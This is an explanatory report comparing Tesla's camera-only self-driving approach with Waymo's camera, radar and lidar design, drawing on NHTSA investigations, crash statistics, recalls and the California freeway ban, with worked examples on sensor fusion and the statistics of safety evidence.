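At a company event in April 2019, Elon Musk and Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, argued for using cameras alone. Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* quotes both at length.

Tesla's case for using only cameras started from the fact that people drive with their eyes and a brain. Road builders convey nearly all the information a driver needs visually, through things such as signs, painted lines and traffic lights. Lidar can measure the shape of a traffic light but can't tell whether it is red. Every driverless car therefore needs very good vision, and Karpathy argued that a car with very good vision needs little else. He called lidar "a crutch" that gives engineers a false sense of progress.

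Musk made a similar argument against detailed maps. He considered a car that depends on a map brittle, because it fails when the road changes, and he thought making a map for a car that doesn't depend on one was a waste of time.

Cameras are also cheap. In 2019 a Waymo car might have carried more than $100,000 of sensors and computers, while Tesla's equipment added perhaps $2,000 to the cost of a car. Someone has to fit each extra sensor, keep it calibrated and eventually replace it. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) point out in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* that a taxi company may manage this upkeep, but that it is far less practical for private cars.

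A company can sell more cars if they are cheaper, and so collect more data from them. By 2019 Tesla had collected over a billion miles of data from its customers' cars, compared with about 10 million for Waymo. An event that occurs once in 100 million miles is almost certain to appear in a billion miles of data, but has only about a 10% chance of appearing in 10 million. When Tesla finds a situation that its software handles badly, it collects similar examples from the fleet, trains on them and sends the new network to the cars.

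A low price could save lives too. Suppose human drivers kill 10 people per billion miles. A cheap driverless car that halves this rate and replaces 100 billion miles of human driving saves 500 lives. An expensive one that cuts the rate by 90% but replaces only 10 billion miles saves 90 lives. This may be the best argument for Tesla's design, but it works only if the cheap car is safer than the drivers it replaces.

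The cost argument has weakened since 2019. Miller reports that one manufacturer's lidar cost more than $75,000 in 2007, but that its units for cars cost about $500 in bulk by 2020. Industry projections put a full set of sensors at $2,000 to $3,000 per car by 2030. But Nebot and Berrio Perez estimate that a Waymo's hardware costs about ten times as much as a Tesla's.

The comparison with human eyes has limits as well. Human drivers also hear sirens and feel the tyres slip, and their eyes use a separate set of cells in the dark. Even so, about 1.19 million people die on the world's roads each year. Human driving shows that vision can be enough for ordinary driving when a human brain interprets it, but not how well today's cameras and networks can do. More data can't fully make up for glare, either. If glare hides the car ahead from the camera, training can at best teach the network to remember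 that car or to slow down.

### Removing the radar and the hand-written code

Tesla's cars once used radar and cameras together. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* reports that Tesla stopped fitting the forward radar in 2021 and soon began disabling it in cars already on the road. A year later it removed the ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances during parking.

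Musk explained the choice at the time by saying that "vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR", as quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, measures how clearly useful information stands out from random error.

Accounts differ on whether radar has returned. Miller writes that Tesla put a better radar in some newer cars in late 2023 and fed its readings into the driving network. But the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, states in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) that FSD relies exclusively on cameras. Some cars may carry a radar that FSD doesn't use. NHTSA's account is probably more reliable on this point because its investigators had documents from Tesla.

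In 2024 Tesla released version 12 of FSD, in which a single network turned camera images into steering and braking. It replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe the usual way to train such a network:

1. The network learns to copy recordings of competent human drivers.
2. Engineers collect situations that it handles badly, including ones in which a driver took over, and create other rare situations in simulation.
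3. The network practises these by trial and error, with rewards for keeping a safe distance, driving smoothly and needing few interventions.
4. Engineers test the new version on recorded drives before they send it to the cars.

When a driver takes over, they demonstrate how to recover from the learner's mistake, as the expert does in DAgger. Tesla's customers provide these corrections on public roads, so a large fleet helps with compounding error as well as rare events.

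However, engineers can't easily find the cause of a mistake. Miller notes that when the car brakes, engineers can't be certain whether the network responded to a red light, a pedestrian or an irrelevant pattern such as a missing manhole cover. They also have to retrain the whole network to correct one fault, which could change its behaviour in other situations.

### Misses and false alarms with two sensors

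Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1% of obstacles, and each falsely detects an obstacle once every 1,000 kilometres. If their errors are independent, their combined error rates depend on the car's braking rule.

| Car brakes when | Obstacles missed per 10,000 | Needless braking per 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor reports an obstacle | 100 | 1 |
| Either sensor reports one | 1 | 2 |
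| Both sensors report one | 199 | almost none |

Braking when either sensor reports an obstacle cuts misses from 1% to 0.01%, but adds the two sensors' false alarms together. Braking only when both agree nearly eliminates false alarms but almost doubles misses. A second sensor can therefore make a car more dangerous if engineers choose the wrong rule.

Under the either-sensor rule, if the car meets one real obstacle per 1,000 kilometres, the second sensor causes about 100 extra needless stops for each miss it prevents. That may be acceptable on a quiet street, but a needless stop on a motorway can kill. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so the public can't tell whether false alarms were to blame.

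The either-sensor rule is also less effective when the same cause can make both sensors miss an obstacle. Designers can avoid choosing between the two rules, for instance by having the car slow gently when one sensor reports an obstacle and brake hard when both do.

Musk's point about noise is more about measurements than alarms. Suppose, in favour of his argument, that the camera's distance estimates are typically off by 1 metre in clear weather and the radar's by 3 metres. In fog, the camera's error grows to 10 metres and the radar's stays the same. The table shows the typical error of four ways of using the two sensors, assuming their errors are independent.

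| Method | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1.0 m | 10.0 m |
| Plain average of the two | 1.6 m | 5.2 m |
| 90% camera, 10% radar | 0.95 m | 9.0 m |
| Best weights for the conditions | 0.95 m | 2.9 m |

In clear weather, a plain average of the camera and radar estimates is worse than the camera alone, so adding radar can make the estimate noisier. With the right weights, radar helps slightly in clear weather and a great deal in fog. But the system has to detect the fog and change the weights, because if it keeps those that were best in clear weather, it loses nearly all the benefit of the radar.

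Miller describes Tesla's early radar as a separate stream with hard overrides, which suggests a fixed rule of this kind. Removing the radar was one way to end the conflicts, and learning better weights would have been another.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's cars have eight cameras with overlapping views, so if one breaks, another may cover part of the scene. But low sun or fog can affect all the forward cameras at once, which is a common-cause failure. When Tesla began dropping radar in 2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' visibility is poor and warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether this software fails.

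| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | A Tesla using FSD kills a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla files its crash report with NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla begins work on an update to the detection system |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens an inquiry after four crashes, covering about 2.4 million cars |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades the inquiry, with nine incidents and one death |
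| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 requests for information |
| 12 August 2026 | Tesla's reply is due |

NHTSA estimates that the upgraded inquiry covers 3,203,754 cars. This figure counts cars with FSD, whether or not they are known to have failed.

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

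A camera-only car can be safe in fog if it slows down enough. If its cameras can see 50 metres and it needs 50 metres to stop from 72 km/h, then 72 km/h is the fastest it can safely go. But if it doesn't detect the fog, it might continue at 108 km/h. It would then need 105 metres to stop, and would hit a stationary vehicle at about 84 km/h. Failing to detect poor visibility is therefore dangerous in itself, whatever sensors the car has.

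The detection system has much the same weakness as a monitor that shares the policy's sensors, because it must use the camera images to assess whether those images are good enough. The driver is meant to be the backup, but fog and glare affect human eyes too, and NHTSA thinks some drivers may not have known that FSD was performing poorly or that they needed to step in.

Tesla estimated that its update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it then. That estimate doesn't cover every later improvement. In April 2025 Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" method that it said eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras, but in March 2026 NHTSA did not know which cars had the updated system.

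There may also have been more than nine such crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes Tesla may have under-reported them for part of the period as a result.

### NHTSA's questions about radar and warnings

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The document's contents are not public, and the title alone doesn't establish that Tesla's engineers thought radar would have prevented these crashes.

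NHTSA also wants to know how far away FSD can detect and identify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately it measures their speed. It asks for tests from before and after the move to cameras alone, and for any comparison between versions.

Several of NHTSA's questions concern the balance between misses and false alarms. The agency asks how Tesla reduced needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made FSD miss more real hazards. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 from red with a chime to yellow and silent. The quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers may be slower to notice a real warning.

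The agency lists 15 public statements and asks whether each is accurate. One is "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", which Musk posted in reply to a claim that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Such statements matter to the design because a driver who believes them is a worse backup to the system.

Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes this stage, an engineering analysis, as the last step of an investigation. NHTSA can then seek a recall or close the case. As of early December 2026, neither Tesla's reply nor an NHTSA decision appears to be public. Much of the reply may stay secret, because Tesla asked NHTSA to keep an earlier one confidential, arguing that its release would help competitors.

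### Two truck crashes before Tesla removed radar

In May 2016 and March 2019, Teslas using Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system, drove into the sides of white lorries crossing highways in Florida. Both crashes were fatal. Miller counts them as evidence against relying on vision and reports that federal investigators found the cameras had failed to detect a white trailer against a bright sky.

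But both cars almost certainly had working radar, since NHTSA dates the move away from using cameras and radar together to mid-2021, so removing radar probably didn't cause the crashes. They are better evidence that a second sensor doesn't help unless the software uses it well. A car that brakes only when both sensors agree will hit a lorry that the camera misses. A car that ignores radar echoes from large stationary objects, to avoid braking for bridges, might also ignore the side of a trailer. Either could explain the crashes, but neither has been established as a cause.

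The two crashes are stronger evidence for using lidar than for using radar. Lidar measures an object's shape directly, so a white trailer against a bright sky is much less of a problem for it.

### Robotaxi crashes in Austin and beyond

In June 2025, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in Model Y cars with an employee in the passenger seat as a safety monitor. *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the cars had been in 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026. Tesla began removing the monitors that month. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, gives newer totals from federal crash reports of 43 robotaxi crashes since July 2025, 24 of them in cars without a monitor.

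| Operation | Crashes | Miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, monitors aboard, to mid-January 2026 | 14 | about 800,000 | 57,000 |
| All driverless robotaxis, to September 2026 | 24 | nearly 2 million | about 80,000 |

Gioino compares the first figure with Tesla's own estimate that an average driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, which means the robotaxis crash four times as often. Their crash rate is more than eight times an NHTSA estimate of one crash per 500,000 miles.

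These comparisons are weak, mainly because they don't count the same events. Companies must report robotaxi crashes that most human drivers would never report. One of the Austin cars backed into an object at 1 mph, and another collided with a bus while stopped. In Dallas, a robotaxi drove over a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger reported seeking medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists this as a crash with a fixed object.

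For most of the first year, Tesla also redacted its descriptions of the crashes. After it released 17 of them in 2026, Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ are not crashing because they are not running* concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes. In many, another driver hit the robotaxi from behind or the side.

The crash counts are also small. Fourteen crashes in 800,000 miles is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. The range for the driverless cars is about one per 56,000 to one per 130,000, so the two rates may not differ. The monitors may also have prevented some crashes in the cars they rode in, and the driverless cars drove in more cities.

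We can learn almost nothing about the death rate from these totals. On American roads, about one person dies per 80 million miles driven. A fleet that killed people at ten times that rate would still have about a 78% chance of driving 2 million miles without killing anyone.

Motorhead found one pattern that doesn't depend on mileage. In five of the crashes, a remote operator was driving the car. In four of those, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the operator took over. Tesla's fallback for a stuck car can therefore cause crashes that are not errors by the driving network.

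On 3 September 2026 Tesla started a service with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The Cybercab crashed eight times in its first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four of the crashes happened in driverless service at no more than about 8 km/h, and that the two with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a test driver.

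### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

Tesla has far more data on FSD in customers' cars. Miller quotes Tesla's November 2025 report of about 2.9 million miles between major collisions with FSD, compared with 505,000 for average American drivers.

A June letter from the Office of Senator Markey (2026), also signed by Senator Richard Blumenthal, lists several problems with Tesla's comparisons. Tesla compared crashes that set off an airbag in its own cars with a broader group of crashes, those in which a vehicle needed towing. It compared its fairly new cars with the whole American fleet, which is much older. It counted a crash against FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before the crash, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. Tesla would therefore leave out a crash if the driver took over from FSD six seconds beforehand.

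Even perfect figures of this kind would measure the cameras and a human driver together. They could show whether supervised FSD is safer than ordinary driving, but not how safe the cameras would be without the driver.

### Whether the law requires a second type of sensor

American regulators have in practice left the choice of sensors to manufacturers. Tesla declared its camera-only Model Y robotaxis capable of driving without human help, and Texas authorised 42 of them, according to Electrek. Tesla itself also certified that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards. NHTSA has opened an audit of that certification, but its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) discusses the missing steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, and does not mention radar or lidar.

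In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved global rules that set a general standard for results. That standard by itself leaves a manufacturer free to try to meet it with cameras alone. More detailed requirements could still make this difficult, for example by setting a distance at which the car must detect a pedestrian in fog.

A rule about results lets companies find cheaper ways to be safe, but regulators then need a way to measure the results. The senators point out in their letter that NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many miles their cars drive. Without that number, nobody outside a company can calculate its crash rate.

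### What the missing sensors can explain

The case against cameras alone is strongest for the crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Radar measures a vehicle's distance and speed directly, and it works almost as well in fog and dust. A car with good radar, and software that relied on it in those conditions, would probably have avoided some of these crashes. The case is weaker for the death in Arizona, because a person reflects radar much more weakly than a car does.

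The robotaxi record provides much less evidence. Forward radar wouldn't have stopped a car from backing into an object at 1 mph. The ultrasonic sensors that Tesla removed might have, but the network could also have planned the manoeuvre badly. Lidar wouldn't have prevented another driver from hitting a stationary robotaxi from behind.

Within the same few years, Tesla removed the radar, replaced its hand-written code with one network and softened the visibility warning, while its public statements encouraged drivers to rely on the system. Any of these could have contributed to a crash in fog, and the public records rarely contain enough detail to separate their effects. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports that federal records of crashes with Tesla's driver assistance were still redacted in November 2026.

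Tesla may have the data for a fairer test. Because it disabled the radar in cars that already had it, engineers could compare the same cars in similar weather before and after the change. They would have to allow for other software updates, and for drivers using the system in new places. NHTSA's request for comparisons between versions might produce something close to this. But the agency asked for total mileage by driving mode and model, not by weather, so even complete mileage figures would not give a crash rate in fog.

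## Waymo's redundant cars, their safety record and their failures

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis that carry cameras, radar and lidar, including kinds of sensor that Tesla gave up. By the end of June 2026 they had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel, over a hundred times as far as Tesla's driverless robotaxis had gone by September. They have a much better crash record than human drivers, yet California banned them from its freeways in November 2026.

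### Three kinds of sensor and a few large models

According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, the three kinds of sensor back each other up and make up for each other's weaknesses. The cars also carry a detailed map, which helps when visibility is poor and frees the computer to process what is new, such as a temporary stop sign.

This design is complex if one counts sensors, but Waymo has been reducing the number of modules. It once had separate models for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and reading traffic lights. It found that such a collection becomes impossible to maintain as a service grows, and now prefers a few large models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes how they produce a path:

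1. A fast network combines the camera, lidar and radar data. It outputs a list of objects and their properties, along with numbers that only other networks can use.
2. A slower model, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes from the camera images. If a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lane is clear, for example, this model can prompt the car to turn around.
3. Another network takes both outputs, predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path.
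4. A separate validation layer checks the path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks it if it breaks one or risks a collision.

Engineers can train the networks in the first three steps together, as they would a single end-to-end network. Waymo keeps the list of objects partly to give the validation layer something definite to check. This layer does the same job as the safety trips on the X-62A, but it is partly learned.

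Waymo calls the layer that checks proposed paths independent, but the model that proposes the paths also supplies signals for validating them, so an object the model misses may be missing from the check too. Waymo also builds its simulator and its "Critic", a program that looks for bad driving, from the same underlying model as the driving software. Improving that model can improve all three, but if it represents ramp closures poorly, for example, the car may ignore them, the simulator may portray them badly and the Critic may fail to flag the mistake. Feedback from riders, city residents and human experts gives Waymo some protection against this.

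In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale at which it operates. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument because, as Axios notes, the standards the company wants regulators to adopt favour a company with more than 15 years of testing.

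Thirumalai also said that when Waymo trained its models, visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with one or more left out. That is the most direct evidence on whether extra sensors help, though Axios gives no figures. Waymo's crash record is less direct evidence, because its cars differ from Tesla's in maps, choice of streets and remote support as well as sensors.

### An outside count of crashes

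The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four cities between 2021 and 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the main difficulty was a mismatch in crash reporting, which also weakens comparisons with Tesla's robotaxis. People fail to report about half of their crashes and a third of those that injure someone.

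The researchers removed duplicate reports, as well as incidents in which the automation was off, the vehicle was not on a public road, or there was no real crash. That left 736 crashes from all companies. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of them to the police. Waymo's cars were in 89 of these, and were driverless in 64 of the 89. Only Waymo had published its mileage, so the study could not calculate a crash rate for any other company.

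| Crashes per mile | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| All four cities | 68% lower |
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher |
| Injury crashes, all cities | 81% lower |
| Single-vehicle crashes, all cities | 85% lower |

Waymo's 64 crashes came in about 50 million driverless miles, or one per 780,000 miles. A 68% reduction implies a rate of about one per 250,000 miles for human drivers. With only 64 crashes, random variation alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. Austin's 4% figure comes from too small a sample to mean much. San Francisco's result is a stronger reason for caution, because the reduction there was less than half as large as in Phoenix.

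The study may understate Waymo's advantage. If people report fewer crashes than the researchers' "reasonable person" would, the human total is too low. But the human average includes drunk or tired drivers and old cars, while Waymo chooses where its cars go and keeps them off the road in some weather. The comparison is a fair guide to what happens when a Waymo replaces an average driver, but weaker evidence that the cars drive as well as a competent human, the standard in the United Nations rules of June 2026.

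### Waymo's own figures

Waymo published a larger comparison in September 2026, covering more than 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. It counts every injury crash, regardless of who was at fault. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. They had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists.

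Waymo estimates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same miles. If that is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes and Waymo's cars had about 185. With counts this large, chance can't explain the gap.

The choice of benchmark matters more. People don't report a third of their injury crashes, so a benchmark adjusted for unreported crashes is 50% higher than one based only on police records. If Waymo's benchmark includes this adjustment, removing it would lower the human total to about 684 and the reduction to 73%, which would still be a large improvement.

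Waymo also supplied the mileage for both analyses, and most of the 50 million miles that IIHS studied are included in the 270 million. IIHS considers the results encouraging "on a limited scale", but warns that the current reporting system can't continuously monitor a large expansion. Koopman's objection to citywide averages applies here too, since the reduction could be 82% overall but smaller in some districts.

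### How many miles would prove fewer deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so they take far more driving to measure. Suppose a fleet causes r deaths per mile on average and the deaths occur independently. The chance of no deaths in n miles is then e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that:

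- deaths per mile < 3 ÷ n

About 1.26 people died per 100 million miles driven on American roads in 2023. A fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher.

| What the fleet has to show | Miles with no deaths | Miles with one death | Miles with two deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than the American average | 240 million | 380 million | 500 million |
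| Half the average | 480 million | 750 million | 1.0 billion |
| One-fifth of the average | 1.2 billion | 1.9 billion | 2.5 billion |

Even a very safe fleet can fail this test. A fleet with a fifth of the average death rate would have about a 45% chance of at least one death in its first 240 million miles.

At least two people had died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars by the end of 2025. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a row of vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another vehicle. In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit the rider and drove away. Neither crash appears to have been the Waymo's fault.

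Waymo's comparison with the American average depends on whether the two fatal crashes are counted. With no deaths in 270 million miles, the upper limit on Waymo's rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, just below the average. With two deaths, the best estimate is 0.74, but the upper limit rises to 2.3. The American average counts deaths regardless of fault, so the fairer comparison includes both crashes. By that measure, Waymo has not yet proved that its cars are in fewer fatal crashes per mile.

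The average is only a rough standard. It counts each death once even if several vehicles were in the crash, so it is too strict for judging a count of every fatal crash that involved a Waymo. But it includes country roads, which are deadlier per mile than city streets, and that makes it too lenient. The 95% reduction in serious crashes is a better reason to expect fewer deaths, because severe injuries and deaths usually have the same causes.

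### School buses and a new software release

The formula also assumes that the same policy drove all n miles, but Waymo regularly changes its software. An update in 2025 made the cars worse at one important task.

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo drove around a stopped bus, near children getting off. The fleet was covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

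In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. The cars had long had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and it had caused no known trouble with school buses. Then a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were blocking it, and moved.

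The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo replaced it between 5 and 17 November. In those eight weeks the cars drove roughly 16 million miles. The fault did not exist in July, so the 100 million miles driven by then could not have revealed it. Taken alone, 16 million miles without a death would show only that the faulty release's death rate was below about 19 per 100 million miles, or 15 times the American average.

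Miles driven on earlier releases still have some value as evidence, since a new release probably behaves like the old one in most situations. Waymo also tests its software over tens of billions of simulated miles. Injuries are common enough to monitor release by release. In 16 million miles, human drivers would have about 60 injury crashes at Waymo's benchmark rate, while Waymo's cars would have about 11. Waymo could therefore detect a release that doubled injury crashes within a couple of months, but one that doubled deaths could go unnoticed for years, as could a fault like this one that hadn't yet hurt anybody.

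The problem continued after the repair. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo correctly stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker, who was the car's human backup, wrongly answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus while children were boarding. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

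In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the repair was adequate. Most of the incidents it knew of happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, counts 19 violations recorded by schools in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March.

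### A flooded road and closed freeway lanes

One of Waymo's five recalls in twelve months concerned school buses. Such recalls seldom require a trip to a garage, because Waymo owns the cars and can change their software or restrict where they drive.

| Recall | Vehicles | Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on while a school bus was still signalling | New software in November 2025 |
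| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for floodwater on faster roads | Smaller operating domain, with a final remedy to follow |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway work zones | New software in June |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Drove in closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving, with a final remedy to follow |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for an officer directing traffic | New software by 6 November |

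The flood recall followed an incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The report doesn't explain why the car didn't stop. The software's designers may have wanted to avoid stopping in fast traffic. That is dangerous on a dry road, but it is usually better than driving into deep water. The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars away from faster roads when and where floods were likely.

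The work-zone recall began with six incidents in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that one rider expected to die, and that Waymo offered three free rides.

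NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes. The software may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognise the work zone, or both. On 16 June, Waymo began installing new software that recognised work zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed a car down if it might be in one. Waymo also took steps to identify planned closures earlier and to let remote workers give more help to a car that had entered one. Its cars returned to freeways on 25 June.

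### The freeway ban

On 5 November 2026 three Waymos drove into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a video in which an officer swerves in front of the Waymo to slow it down. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that the Waymo had briefly driven onto the shoulder.

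California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), it called them "an imminent hazard to public safety". A DMV spokesman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the latest incidents had come after the restrictions and corrections that followed 18 May. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets, but planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

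The recall documents showed that the problem went beyond the DMV's two examples. Rivers reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of November.

The other November recall followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo had obeyed an officer directing traffic at a junction, but something temporarily hid the officer. The car did not stay stopped. A lorry passing between a car and an officer can block the view of both the cameras and the lidar, so the car needs to remember the officer's last signal, as a human driver would.

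Before Waymo can return to California's freeways, it must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The formula for deaths gives an idea of how much evidence that could take. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need them to encounter about 3,000 varied closures, all while running the same software, without entering any.

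### A power cut and too many questions

In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) mentions videos of Waymos stopped at intersections. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. So many cars sent requests at once that the replies were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

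Each car had working sensors and a sensible fallback, but the cars shared a group of human helpers that was too small when many cars needed help at once. Suppose 800 cars each send one request every four hours, and a worker needs 30 seconds to answer it. The cars send 200 requests an hour, and three workers can answer 360. If a power cut makes every car send three requests an hour, the total rises to 2,400, and after an hour more than 2,000 are still unanswered.

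A power cut is a common-cause failure for the whole fleet, just as the overflow was for both units on Ariane 5. Designers can prepare for power cuts by giving the cars a rule they can follow without help, or by having them pull over before the queue of help requests grows. Hiring enough staff for the worst day would mean paying most of them to sit idle on other days.

### Why extra sensors did not prevent these failures

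Better sensors would probably have made little difference in most of these cases. The car at the flood had detected the water. The cars that drove past school buses in 2025 had first stopped or slowed for them, and their sensors "remained fully functional", according to NHTSA's report. In the Bay Area, the cars drove between cones they had presumably detected. The software had the necessary information but gave another goal more weight or did not work out what it meant.

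Suppose a car wrongly enters one closed lane in 1,000 because its sensors miss the closure, and another one in 1,000 because its driving policy gives a detected closure too little priority. That makes 20 wrong entries in 10,000 encounters. If the sensors missed only a tenth as many closures, the total would fall to 11. If they missed only a hundredth as many, it would still be about 10, nearly all of them caused by the policy.

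A second policy could catch some of these mistakes, which is the purpose of the validation layer. The layer is supposed to check paths against traffic laws, so it should have rejected any path that illegally passed a school bus with its stop arm out. The recall report doesn't mention the layer. Perhaps the layer did not include this law, or perhaps it relied on the same mistaken prediction about blocking the bus. A check on priorities has to be as independent as a check on sensors, but engineers may find that harder to arrange, since two teams can easily agree on a sensible-sounding rule such as "don't block a bus".

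Sensors also have limits. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica during morning drop-off. Waymo told NHTSA that the child had minor injuries, and NHTSA is investigating. When a parked vehicle hides a child from every sensor, the main protection is for the car to slow down in advance.

### One mistake in thousands of cars

Human drivers make different mistakes from one another. If 1,000 drivers pass a confusing set of cones and each has a 1% chance of misreading it, about ten will drive into the closure. If 1,000 cars run the same software, and it misreads one such layout in 100, the average per site is also ten, but all 1,000 cars may drive into the closure at one site and none at the other 99.

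The seven entries on 18 May fit this pattern. Even if Waymo's cars had been entering work zones once every two days on average, seven independent entries in one day would happen only about once in a million days. The entries must have had a common cause, which could have been the software, the layout of the cones or both.

Fleets also have an advantage over human drivers, because an operator can use one car's mistake to correct all the others. Waymo took 12 days to install its first school-bus fix in more than 3,000 cars, faster than any driving school could retrain 3,000 people. An operator could also warn the other cars about a closure as soon as one has driven into it.

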